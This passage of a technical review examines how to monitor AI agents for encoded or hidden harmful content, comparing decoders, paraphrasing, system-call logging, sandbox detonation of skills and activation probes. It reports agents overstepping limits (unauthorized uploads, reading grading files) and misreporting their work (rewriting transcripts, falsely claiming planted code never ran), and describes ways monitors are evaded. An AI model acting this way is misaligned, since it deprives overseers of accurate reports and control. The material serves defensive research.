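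Ahmed and colleagues tested decoding before review on 100 harmful requests in base64. Their system caught all 100 with the decoding step and 7 without it, and the average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63 with decoding. Decoding and the other preliminary checks together added less than a tenth of a millisecond per message. For short text in a known code, decoding therefore greatly improves detection with negligible delay.

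All 100 encoded requests in the test were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the filter would wrongly flag harmless encoded content, such as an attachment or login token. One version of the classifier wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless ordinary messages. The filter's check for base64, as the paper defines it, also accepts any four characters from the base64 alphabet, including words like "home" and "bill". An agent's log contains thousands of such words.

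Decoding also can't help when the classifier misjudges plain text. Ahmed and colleagues tried 60 harmful requests presented as research or education, and the classifier caught none at its normal threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, reportedly with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless messages. That last figure needs checking, because the paper also reports 95.2% precision for the same classifier at the higher threshold, so about one in 20 flagged messages was harmless. Both sets of harmless messages came from the same source, so it is hard to see how a lower threshold could produce fewer false alarms.

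### Spotting a code without reading it

A decoder works only for codes on its list. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a way to detect that text is encoded without knowing the code. It relies on how models divide text into tokens. Common words usually get a token each, because they appeared often when developers built the vocabulary. Encoded text contains few familiar words, so it breaks into more and shorter pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a passage from a famous speech, first in English and then with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet:

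```
English    613 characters / 128 tokens = 4.79 characters per token
shifted    613 characters / 294 tokens = 2.09 characters per token
threshold                                2.92 characters per token
```

The filter treats any text below the threshold as encoded. In tests on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each, including base64 and reversed text, its accuracy was above 99% with each of four tokenizers, though each tokenizer needed its own threshold. The filter can still detect a short encoded string inside a normal message by applying the same test to a few tokens at a time.

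Their results also allow a rough estimate of the filter's false-positive rate. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. This similarity suggests that most errors were the same plain prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, and if each comparison used equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, the filter flagged about 0.8% of the plain ones. That rate is low for a chatbot, but it would mean about 8,000 false flags per million plain messages.

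The rate would probably be higher for an agent, because the test used English prompts, whereas agents handle file paths, identification numbers and minified code, which may also break into short tokens. The ratio works poorly for Chinese and Arabic too, so Zychlinski and Kainan use a second tokenizer to recognize those scripts first. The method detects encoding rather than harm, so a photograph attached to an email and a stolen password could both fall below the threshold. The method is therefore more useful for finding content that the decoders missed than for deciding what to block.

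### Rewriting instead of decoding

A designer can also have a model paraphrase everything the agent reads, in the hope that hidden instructions won't survive. This is an attempt at the active warden's job, but an instruction can be part of the meaning that a paraphrase preserves. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well paraphrasing works by planting malicious instructions in files, program output and other material that agents encountered during realistic computer tasks. The agent's own model rewrote each passage of ordinary prose as neutral information without commands before the agent read it.

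They compared defenses on a set of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them:

| Defense | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, an external safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, an external safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Labeling everything the agent reads with its source | 25.7% |
| Telling the agent to follow only the original task | 14.3% |

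Paraphrasing lowered the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points, but attacks on two of the five models became slightly more successful. The paraphraser may restate an instruction as a fact about what the task requires, which could make it more persuasive, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The paraphraser also had to leave code, file paths and structured data unchanged because the agent needed them to be exact, and agents spend much of their time on such material.

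The test covered planted instructions in general, not encoded ones in particular, and some defenses ran on fewer tasks than others. Still, labeling the source of text reduced attacks about twice as much as rewriting the text did, so a normalizer that decodes a string should also pass on where the string came from. Otherwise, decoding could make things worse by turning an instruction that a weak model couldn't read into one that it can. The same risk applies to the monitor, since attackers already write hidden text for AI scanners.

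### Several defenses together

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) examined systems that combine protective instructions to the model, filters written in ordinary code and a second model that checks the text. Together, these layers reduced attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%. Maloyan also sorted the successful attacks from a 2024 competition into four classes. Two of them changed the form of the text, by encoding characters or splitting words, and Maloyan recommends normalizing the input, among other countermeasures.

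The competition is from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The result also covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much normalization contributed. A remaining success rate of 15% to 25% is high if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time at a 15% success rate, and about 94% of the time at 25%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker may repeat a failed idea or learn from it, but a filter that stops most single attempts may still not stop a persistent attacker.

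### A million steps

Whether decoding helps a reviewer depends on how rare harmful content is. In a hypothetical example, an organization's agents take a million steps in a month. Of these, 20,000 involve encoded content, and ten of those are harmful.

If the organization flags every encoded step, its reviewers get 20,000 alerts. All ten harmful steps are among them, but so are 19,990 attachments, icons and login tokens. If the organization decodes first, a monitor can judge what the content says. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

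```
harmful steps flagged     10     x 90%  =    9
harmless steps flagged    19,990 x  1%  =  200
total alerts                            =  209
```

| | Flag all encoding | Decode, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 20,000 | 209 |
| Harmful steps among them | 10 | 9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 23 |
| Reading time at 3 minutes each | 1,000 hours | 10.5 hours |

Decoding misses one more harmful step in theory, but it would probably catch more in practice. Nobody will read 20,000 alerts carefully, and people miss far more targets when they are that rare. With decoding, a person could read all 209 alerts in less than two working days, and would see readable messages instead of strings of symbols.

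Reviewers' workload depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At 5.4%, the rate that Ahmed and colleagues report for one classifier, there would be about 1,090 alerts, and only one in 121 would be real. At 0.1%, there would be 29 alerts, nearly a third of them real. The detection rate affects workload less because only ten steps are harmful, but a missed one could still do serious damage.

The example also leaves out the other 980,000 steps. If the monitor checks those with the same 1% false-positive rate, it produces another 9,800 alerts, and the 209 from encoded content become a small share of the total. An organization that can't review all of them might reasonably prioritize alerts where decoding revealed something the original concealed.

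### Where decoding fails

The calculation assumes that the monitor can decode everything. An agent that can write programs can also use its own encoding, which no list of decoders will cover. A filter like Zychlinski and Kainan's might flag the encoded text as unusual, but it couldn't recover the message.

Encryption is a harder problem than encoding, because a reviewer who knows the method still needs the key. Handley and colleagues acknowledge that a normalizer can do little about an encrypted channel between two machines if an attacker controls both. For keys it controls, an organization can have the harness create and store every key that an agent uses, so that a reviewer can decrypt the content later. That doesn't help with files that arrive already encrypted. Some strings can't be decoded at all. For example, software often identifies a file by a hash, a short string calculated from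 the file's contents, and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

A string can also have more than one valid reading. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested the tools AI services use to retrieve web pages. Web servers send each file with a label declaring its type. The study served the same file under five labels, and OpenAI's tool used the label, not the contents, to decide whether to accept it. Google's tool refused every XML file with one label but read most of those with another. A normalizer that ignored the label could therefore show a reviewer text that the agent never received.

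One answer is to check every plausible reading. Handley and colleagues found this workable when there were only a few readings, such as whether a computer treated the Backspace or the Delete key as erasing the last letter. But the number of combinations grows quickly when each piece is ambiguous and affects the meaning of the others. Twenty such pieces with two readings each would give more than a million combinations. If the pieces don't affect each other's meaning, the monitor needs to check only 40 readings.

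Filters that check one message at a time can miss content that is split across several messages. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a filter for AI agents, lists disguised and encoded text among the attacks it covers, and its fast mode takes about 50 milliseconds per check. It keeps no memory of earlier messages, which makes it fast and easy to deploy, but its scope deliberately excludes risks that appear only across several steps. A normalizer for whole trajectories has to keep earlier content and recheck it when new pieces arrive, which takes more memory and time.

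Archives can take far more computing resources to decode than text, because a small one can expand to thousands of times its size, so the procedure limits depth, size and time. Handley and colleagues warned that attackers could deliberately overload a normalizer, and that designers must decide what happens then. An attacker can get past the normalizer by overloading it if it then lets unchecked content through, or can halt legitimate work if it then blocks everything.

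Decoding can destroy evidence if the decoded version replaces the original. An investigator may need the exact bytes to match a file to a known attack or to show that nobody has altered it. Keeping both versions preserves this evidence, but passwords and personal details that were hard to read in the original log then appear in plain text. The decoded copies therefore need tighter access rules than the original log.

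Finally, harmless text can look sinister after decoding. For example, the order code `Z3Vu` is valid base64 for "gun", even though nobody encoded that word. About one in a thousand random four-character codes decodes to three lowercase letters, so a shop with a million such codes would have about a thousand that do, and a few of those would spell something alarming. A reviewer who saw only the decoded word might take it for a hidden message, but could dismiss it in seconds if it appeared beside the original with a note that it came from a column of order codes.

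### Content that won't decode

A normalizer will mark some content "not decoded", and the organization has to decide what happens to it. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 encoded steps are marked this way, including five of the ten harmful ones. That share of the harmful steps may be realistic, because someone hiding a harmful message has more reason than most to use a code that the monitor can't read.

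| Policy for undecoded steps | Total alerts | Harmful steps stopped or flagged | Harmless steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them | About 194 | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Send them to a person | About 1,194 | 9 or 10 | 0 |
| Block them | About 194 | 9 or 10 | 995 |

Human review is weaker than the middle row suggests, because the person receives a string that no tool could decode and has only its source, its destination and the agent's explanation to go on. Many of the five harmful steps could pass this review. Blocking is more reliable, but it also stops 995 harmless steps, and users whose work is often blocked will ask for exceptions or switch the filter off.

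Blocking files that can't be decoded also stops some steps that make an organization more secure, such as encrypting backups, password-protecting payroll files and signing software. Sending such files to a person isn't dependable either. A normalizer would probably have marked some XZ Utils test files as undecodable, but the maintainers already had an innocent explanation for them.

An organization can reduce the cost by considering what the agent is about to do with the content:

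| Undecoded content | Possible rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup going to its usual storage | Allow it and record the size and destination | A backup could contain something it shouldn't |
| Password-protected attachment | Ask the user for the password | The task waits for an answer |
| Program with unreadable parts | Block it unless its hash matches a trusted release | New and custom software needs manual approval |
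| Unknown string going to a new address | Block it | Some logins and data transfers fail |

Before blocking a step, the harness can prompt the agent to resubmit it in a readable form. An agent that compressed a file for convenience can send it uncompressed, which lets the reviewer see the contents without anyone writing a new decoder. This won't work when another system requires the encoding, as email does for attachments. It also doesn't prove that the two versions match, so the harness should discard the original request and carry out only the version the reviewer has read.

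## Can a monitor judge content by what it does when run?

A monitor that can't decode a file may still be able to watch what the file does when the agent runs it. To open a file, start another program or contact another computer, an ordinary program has to send the operating system a request, called a system call. The request has to give the real location of the file or the real address of the computer, even if the program arrived in base64 or inside an encrypted archive. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to malicious software. An attacker can change how the code looks or where it is stored, but to steal a password the code still has to read the password and send it somewhere.

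A log of system calls would fill most of the gaps in the shop example, where the trajectory contained only `python total.py` and a number. If the script was harmless, a summary of its system calls might look like this:

```
started      python total.py
read         orders.csv
read         214 files that belong to Python
changed      nothing
contacted    nobody
```

The owner could now say which files the script opened and whether it contacted another computer. The log still wouldn't show whether the total is right, because the program adds up the orders in its own memory, which needs no system call.

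### What the trajectory leaves out

Bühler and colleagues give examples of how much a single action in the trajectory can hide. In the bibliography task described earlier, the agent wrote a short program to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of academic publications. The trajectory records one action, while the system log shows 35 connections to Crossref. They also constructed a malicious example, in which a helper script sends the user's private login keys to an outside address and then carries out the check the user expected. The trajectory shows a single command that finished successfully, but the system log shows the script opening a key file and then connecting to the outside address.

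A system log is also harder for the agent to alter than the agent's own transcript. An operating system's kernel (the privileged core that handles system calls) writes the audit trail. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent program writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. In its tests, two of the three command-line agents rewrote their transcripts when run in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

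An independent record can also expose a false or incomplete final report. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, gave 15 models a routine data-processing task in a folder that contained a planted file. The file could run during the agent's normal work, and it only wrote a marker to the disk. It ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those the agent didn't mention the security problem in its final report. In three trials the agent reported that the planted code had not run, although in one of them a file monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded 19 runs.

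Inspecting the folder afterwards would not have been reliable either, because the agent deleted or overwrote the marker in 10 of the 62 trials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) likewise recommends capturing events immediately, since an agent's later actions may undo their effects. In one other trial, the agent saved its own report where the marker would have appeared. A simple check for the marker counted this as a run of the planted code, and Yang and colleagues needed both the command history and the file log to establish that the code had never run.

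### Watching agents do ordinary work

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues released in October 2026, runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine. It records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program the agent starts, then summarizes which commands ran, which files they read or changed, and which computers they contacted. Fixed rules produce the summary, so the same log always gives the same summary and no AI model has to interpret the log.

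Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. They looked only at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. Two researchers read AgentSpy's summaries and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 (18%). The agent had used the network without being asked in eight, explored the machine in five and read the files used for grading in six (7%), with some overlap. All six involving grading files came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which accounted for 27 of the 88 combinations. In two further findings, the same model had run the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

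The 18% includes every combination in which at least one of three runs contained unrelated activity. Some of that activity was mild, such as an extra web search, so the figure is not a rate of misconduct, but it does show how much a passing test can conceal. Bühler and colleagues also cite a more serious case that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without authorization to get a web address it could cite. A list of the computers the agent contacted would include that site, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

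A second test looked for attacks, using rules that raise an alert if a program reads passwords or keys, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs software from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges, or contacts a computer that isn't on an approved list. Bühler and colleagues took one malicious skill from each of five attack categories. They ran each skill five times with the instruction that led the agent to the harmful script and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs.

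| Attack category | Did AgentSpy detect it when the agent carried it out? |
|---|---|
| Data theft | Yes, every time |
| Destruction of data | Yes, every time |
| Denial of service | Yes, every time |
| Malware | Yes, every time |
| Backdoor | No |

The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of the 18. In the other four, the script had created a backdoor by adding an outside address, to which the project's code could later be sent, to the settings of Git, the program that stores a project's history. This broke none of the rules, because agents are allowed to change files in their own workspace and nothing was sent during the run. A rule against new addresses would have detected the change, but it would also flag tasks where adding one is normal.

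AgentSpy raised no false alarms, but only 32 of the 50 runs could have produced one, since the other 18 contained real attacks. Even if the 32 runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The runs were repeats of five tasks, so the uncertainty is greater than that. The results also provide little evidence of how well AgentSpy would detect other attacks in each category, because each category had only one example.

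### Running a suspicious skill on purpose

AgentSpy records what an agent does during a task, but an organization deciding whether to install a skill needs to know what the skill might do. It can run the skill in a sandbox first. SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a working agent for this run because a skill's instructions have no effect until an agent follows them.

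Some skills create new instructions when they run, so a reviewer who reads the package beforehand won't see them. SkillDetonate watches for new instruction files and gives them to the agent to follow, as if they had been in the package from the start. When Ji and colleagues turned this feature off, detection of skills that unpacked their instructions this way fell from 95.3% to 30%.

SkillDetonate also tracks where sensitive data goes. The idea comes from information-flow control, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces back to work by Denning in 1976. When the agent tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing login keys, it receives a unique marker instead of the contents. If that marker later appears in something the agent writes, the agent must have got it from the sensitive file. For other programs, SkillDetonate assumes that once a program has read marked data, everything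 it writes afterwards is marked too:

```
file of login keys    marked as sensitive
   |  a script reads it
script                now marked
   |  the script writes an encrypted file
encrypted file        now marked
   |  another program reads it and contacts an unapproved computer
alert
```

Even if the script compressed, encoded or encrypted the keys, SkillDetonate would still raise the alert without decoding anything. But it also marks unrelated output as sensitive, such as a shopping list that a program writes after reading a key. Tracking is still far more precise than raising an alert whenever a skill touches a sensitive file or the network. Without tracking, detection fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%.

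The 96.7% comes from a benchmark of 150 malicious skills, each tested in its original form and two rewritten versions. Scanners that judge a skill by its appearance did far worse on the rewritten versions. The 2% false-positive rate represents 3 false alarms in 150 tests, which covered 50 harmless skills in three forms each. SkillDetonate also detected 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills. Ji and colleagues had started with 703 but left out those whose effects they could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed every skill they left out, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

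Most of the misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was no harmful effect to detect. Another agent might still follow the same instruction. Other misses happened because the skill needed an account or a working server that the sandbox lacked, and a few tests ran out of time.

### Choosing the test to fit the risk

A sandbox without the right files may never trigger the harmful part of a skill. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by designing tests around each skill. An AI model first works out which tools and data the skill is likely to use and what could go wrong. It then writes a plausible user request and sets up the conditions in which harm would show. For example, the sandbox for a skill that organizes files might contain a file of fake login details, to test whether the skill selects it and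 sends it elsewhere. If the skill needs an email program, the sandbox can provide a fake one that records how the skill tries to use it.

Runtime Skill Audit detected 44 of 50 malicious skills (88%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones (8%). When Lan and Xiao removed its stored knowledge of attack patterns and earlier tests, detection fell to 82% and false positives doubled to 16%. The 88% isn't directly comparable with SkillDetonate's 97% or 87%, because the two systems were tested on different skills.

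Runtime Skill Audit and SkillDetonate also differ in what they count as a detection. In one of Lan and Xiao's tests, the agent read a script that would have sent out login details, recognized the danger and refused to run it. Runtime Skill Audit still classed the skill as harmful because the log included the text of the script. This avoids SkillDetonate's most common kind of miss, but it relies on a model reading and understanding the script. If neither the agent nor the evaluator could read it, a refusal would leave little evidence of whether the skill was harmful.

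Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much run-time evidence adds to reading. They gave the same AI system different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Contents and a scan for suspicious patterns | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
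| Contents and run-time evidence | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

Run-time evidence improved detection and cut false alarms by three-quarters. The pattern scan alone made the system much too cautious about calling a skill malicious, but it added five detections when combined with the run-time evidence. Each skill ran only once, so another run might give somewhat different results. The agent in the sandbox was also told to skip dangerous steps and record them, so some of the "run-time" evidence describes steps that a skill called for but the agent never carried out.

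A monitor can reach the wrong verdict even when its run-time evidence is good. One of the five false alarms involved a skill for looking up research. Its run-time risk score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35, but the AI system gave it a final score of 92 and called it malicious. The system had treated a documented installation command and the normal use of an access key as signs of an attack.

The published error rates also allow a rough estimate of the workload for a marketplace. Suppose it has 30,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, close to the one in 300 that ESET reported:

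| | SkillDetonate | Runtime Skill Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 87 | 88 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 598 | 2,392 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 8 | 1 in 28 |

Both false-positive rates come from small samples, so the real workload could be quite different. A person might be able to check 685 alerts for a whole marketplace, especially if each alert showed the file the skill had read and the address it had contacted. At about two and a half minutes per skill, SkillDetonate would need about 1,275 hours of running time, though many tests could run at once.

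### Running a command before approving it

Auditing skills in advance doesn't cover the commands an agent writes while working. *Shall We Approve?* gives an example of why these are hard to judge from their text. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. It does this in one project, but another project's settings make it delete the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

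Caper, a proposed system, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command in isolation before anyone approves it. It then gives a separate AI model a short report of the effects, such as changed files, access to passwords and attempts to contact other computers. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer.

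With Caper, 6.7% of the first set of tasks described earlier ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for approval systems that judge the text. On the second set, where the danger lay inside a tool that the command started, the rate was 7.8%, compared with 62.7% for Claude Code's auto mode. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks in that set had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked one of these twins. An approver that relies on the text can't do well on both the dangerous tasks and their twins, because it has to treat identical commands alike.

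Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or a stolen file once it has left the machine. Caper therefore blocks outside connections during the trial run and reports any attempts to connect. Some legitimate commands need a connection, such as those that download a software library, so an organization would have to allow certain sites. The final decision still depends on an AI model's judgment about whether the effects fit the user's request.

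### Harm without an unusual effect

All these systems can catch a harmful effect only if it occurs during monitoring. A skill might act only on a certain date, with a particular account or after several weeks of use. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that a clean run in a sandbox doesn't prove a skill safe, and Lan and Xiao say the same of their targeted tests. Some malicious software also behaves differently when there are signs that it is being examined. Ji and colleagues suggest more realistic sandboxes and repeated runs with varied instructions, but don't expect any sandbox to reveal every hidden behavior.

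Monitoring an agent during its real work avoids the differences between a sandbox and the real environment, but many harmful actions use the same system calls as legitimate ones. In the invoice fraud described earlier, the system log would show only an email program contacting its usual server. The harm depends on who receives the money, which rules about files and connections can't detect.

Persuasion can leave even less evidence. An agent that talks a user into approving a bad payment only has to display text, which it also does in normal use. Ji and colleagues left social-engineering attacks out of their benchmark, so the 97% figure doesn't cover them. Data tracking has a related weakness once an agent works with real text instead of markers. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may summarize or translate what it has read, or let it influence a later choice. If a hostile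 web page leads an agent to prefer one supplier, the order may contain no words from the page.

An agent can make a false report without making an unusual system call, but a system log can sometimes disprove the report, such as a claim that all tests passed when no test program ever started. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents that claim to have made software faster. Most such claims come without measurements, and kernel records can help to show whether the software now works as the agent described. These records would not help to check a claim such as that sales fell because of the weather.

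*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that follows an agent's influence from one program to another through the files they share. In a controlled test, it reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, including a step in which an unrelated program later read the agent's file. The ordinary application log contained only the agent's part. But the monitor can't follow information that programs pass through some covert channels, such as timing, and it doesn't cover every way of reading and writing a file.

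### When the system log is unreadable too

Recording system calls adds little to an agent's running time. Cui and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%, and *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.9% across three coding tasks. Interpreting the records is the greater difficulty. Zheng and colleagues write that low-level events are "meaningless noise" without the instructions that led to them. For example, a program writing a file looks much the same in these records whether the file contains a sales report or malware.

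AgentSight tries to supply the missing context by recording both the system calls and the messages between the agent and its model. It links the two by timing, by which program started which, and by names that appear in both. In one test, an agent read a hidden instruction on a web page and sent out a file of user account information. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes, and a second AI model correctly identified the attack. But when six agents worked together on a software project, 3,153 events remained after the same kind of merging.

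Caper condenses its logs even further. For the earlier script that read a file of secrets, the raw log was 165 kilobytes and the report was 3.4. The approver can't consider what Caper leaves out, so the report also includes the number of omitted events. Omissions can matter because an event that looks ordinary may be the important one, as the change to the Git settings was in AgentSpy's test.

If reviewers hand the reading to AI models, they again have to find a way to check the models' work. When METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving many agents, it had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. It had to delegate much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents", and the data was missing a small part of the activity under investigation. Those transcripts were in words, and complete system logs for the same runs would probably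 have been much longer.

Reviewers can narrow their search by using one record to find the relevant part of the other. The two researchers who examined AgentSpy's summaries began with the files, commands and contacted computers, and turned to the trajectory only when they couldn't tell what the agent was trying to do. A reviewer can use an alert that an agent contacted an unfamiliar computer to find the exact step, but may then need to read the agent's reasoning to judge whether the connection was an attack, a mistake or a sensible way to do the job.

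## Can the agent's internal activations show what it has understood?

A system log records what an agent did with a file, but not whether the agent understood it. The best place to check is the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes while processing text. An encoded message looks like noise to a reviewer, but if the model understands it, the activations may represent its meaning much as they would if it were written in plain English.

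In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested this on a model they had trained to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They used the logit lens, which takes activations from partway through the model and applies the final step that normally turns them into words. Although the model was writing in cipher, the likeliest words in its middle-to-late layers were English, and they matched the correct translation best at around layer 58. Fang and Marks joined these words into a rough transcript and had a second model rewrite it as a readable paragraph. This recovered much of the reasoning without using the cipher's rule. They acknowledge that their training method may have left the model's English representations unusually intact. A code that a model developed by itself might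 not map onto English as neatly.

### How a probe works

Most monitoring doesn't need a full translation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a conversation is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

```
z = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + ... + wn × hn + b
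p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

h = activations    w = weights    b = constant

z = -3:  p =  5%
z =  0:  p = 50%
z =  2:  p = 88%
```

To train a probe, developers label conversations as harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activations. A program then adjusts the probe's weights and constant, without changing the model, until the probe gives high probabilities to the harmful conversations and low probabilities to the harmless ones.

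Probes take little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 262,000 parameters and compares it with an AI classifier that added about 90 million.

### The cipher experiment

In their main tests, He and colleagues built probes for three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one set of probes to detect requests related to biological weapons, using data from earlier research on attempts to get past a model's safeguards. One of the test sets for these probes contained about 7,000 harmful conversations and 11,000 harmless ones from a public collection of chatbot use. Another, harder test set contained conversations about biology, only some of which broke the rules.

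Judging each token separately would cause many false alarms, since a novelist inventing a disease may well mention Ebola. The probe therefore averages its scores over windows of 16 consecutive tokens. If "Ebola" scores 10 and the 15 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is about −0.3, which gives a probability of 42%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the probability is 88%. During training, the score for a whole conversation is the average of its eight highest windows. These windows can overlap, so together they may cover as few as 23 tokens.

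For the cipher test, He and colleagues took probes trained on the ordinary Llama model and applied them to text in five ciphers. They first used the ordinary model, which couldn't read the ciphers, and then versions of it that could. They did not retrain the probes. These are the AUROC scores for their main design, where 50% is guessing:

| Type of cipher | Model can't read it | Model can read it |
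|---|---|---|
| Letters as numbers | 61.26% | 97.97% |
| Letters reordered | 61.95% | 98.78% |
| Grid coordinates | 61.49% | 97.07% |
| Neighboring letters swapped | 64.17% | 98.94% |
| Letters substituted | 61.50% | 98.72% |

The other three designs showed the same pattern. Across all four, scores ranged from 57.00% to 67.17% when the model couldn't read the cipher, and from 96.48% to 98.94% when it could. The paper's headline figure is 98.85%.

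The main design scored 99.90% on plain text, so the ciphers still lowered its score. The probe ranked a harmless conversation above a harmful one about 0.1% of the time in plain text, and between 1.1% and 2.9% of the time in cipher. The plain-text score also suggests that the test used the easier of the two biological sets. A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a monitor needs. On a version of AUROC limited to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the Llama probe scored 96.00% on the easier set and 68.29% on the harder one, both in plain text. The paper doesn't report this measure for the ciphers.

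### What a low score means

The encoded text was no easier for a person to read in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Only the model's ability to read it had changed, and the probe's performance changed with it. A probe therefore detects what this model has understood rather than the text's content.

Probing the agent's activations helps when the agent can decode something its monitor can't. A probe on the agent's model doesn't need a separate decoder, and if the agent learns to read a new code, the same probe may start to detect harmful content in it. But a probe on the monitor's model would show only what the monitor had understood. An organization that switches its agent to a different model also needs a new probe, because activations have different meanings in a different network.

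A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the text may be harmless, the model may not have understood it, or the model may represent the meaning in a form that the probe can't detect. Telling these apart requires a separate test of whether the model can read the encoding.

A probe can score well even when the model hasn't understood the text. *Unread or Unenforced* applied probes to two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, while they processed 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 altered forms. A conventional significance test found a usable signal in 17 forms for one classifier and 12 for the other. But the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and the difference survived encoding, so a probe could score well by detecting length alone. With a control for length, the counts fell to 6 and 7, and a further check reduced both to 4. The largest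 effect in the first analysis, which had seemed to show a classifier representing harmful content in a cipher, also disappeared. That classifier's underlying model couldn't decode the cipher at all. Length could also explain why the scores in the cipher experiment were closer to 60% than to 50% when the model couldn't read the text.

One result held up under the checks for both classifiers. When prompts contained scattered invisible characters, the activations showed the harmful content in 8 of 100 harmful prompts for one classifier and 7 for the other, yet the classifiers passed those prompts as safe. Such failures call for better training in what to block. Training in decoding more formats wouldn't help, because the classifier has already recognized the content. The paper reports no result either way for genuine ciphers, because a linear probe's failure to find content doesn't prove that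 the content is absent.

### When a program does the decoding

An agent can act on encoded content without understanding it. For example, it can pass a string to a program that decodes it and runs the result. The model then processes the string, the command and perhaps a line of output, but not the string's meaning, so even a perfect probe would find nothing about that meaning in the model's activations.

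| What happens to the content | Does the model process its meaning? | What a probe could detect |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the encoded text unaided | Yes, if it can decode it | The meaning |
| A tool decodes it and prints the result | Yes, as plain text | The meaning |
| A script decodes it, then saves or runs the result | No | At most, a suspicion or a plan |
| The agent writes the content, then encodes it | Yes, before encoding | The meaning, while the agent is writing |

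The shop's customer note could fall into either of the middle rows. In the original run, the model received the decoded "Hi!" as ordinary text. If a script had instead decoded and saved all the notes, a threat in one of them would not have shown up in the model's activations.

The last row separates an agent that takes part in the harm from one that somebody else is using to cause it. An agent that composes a harmful script has to process what the script does, even if it then encodes the script. A probe on every token the agent writes could catch this, but a probe on only the final command could miss it. An agent that downloads and runs a stranger's encoded script may represent only the task it was given, not the harm. System-call monitoring suits that case better because it doesn't depend on what the agent knew.

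A harness could turn the case in the third row into the one in the second by decoding the content and having the model read it before anything runs. The probe would then have relevant activations to read. This would also expose the agent to any instructions in the content, so having a separate copy of the model without tools read it would be safer.

None of this has had much testing. The experiment by He and colleagues used conversations, not agents with tools. They leave the study of instructions hidden in retrieved documents to future work.

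### Harmful and legitimate work on the same subject

Even when a model has fully understood a request, a probe may respond to the request's topic instead of what the person wants done. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic, such as deploying a malicious program and analyzing one during an authorized investigation. Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones, and applied the probes unchanged to 70 pairs.

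| | Ordinary requests | Same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 99.6–99.9% | 70.1–86.0% |
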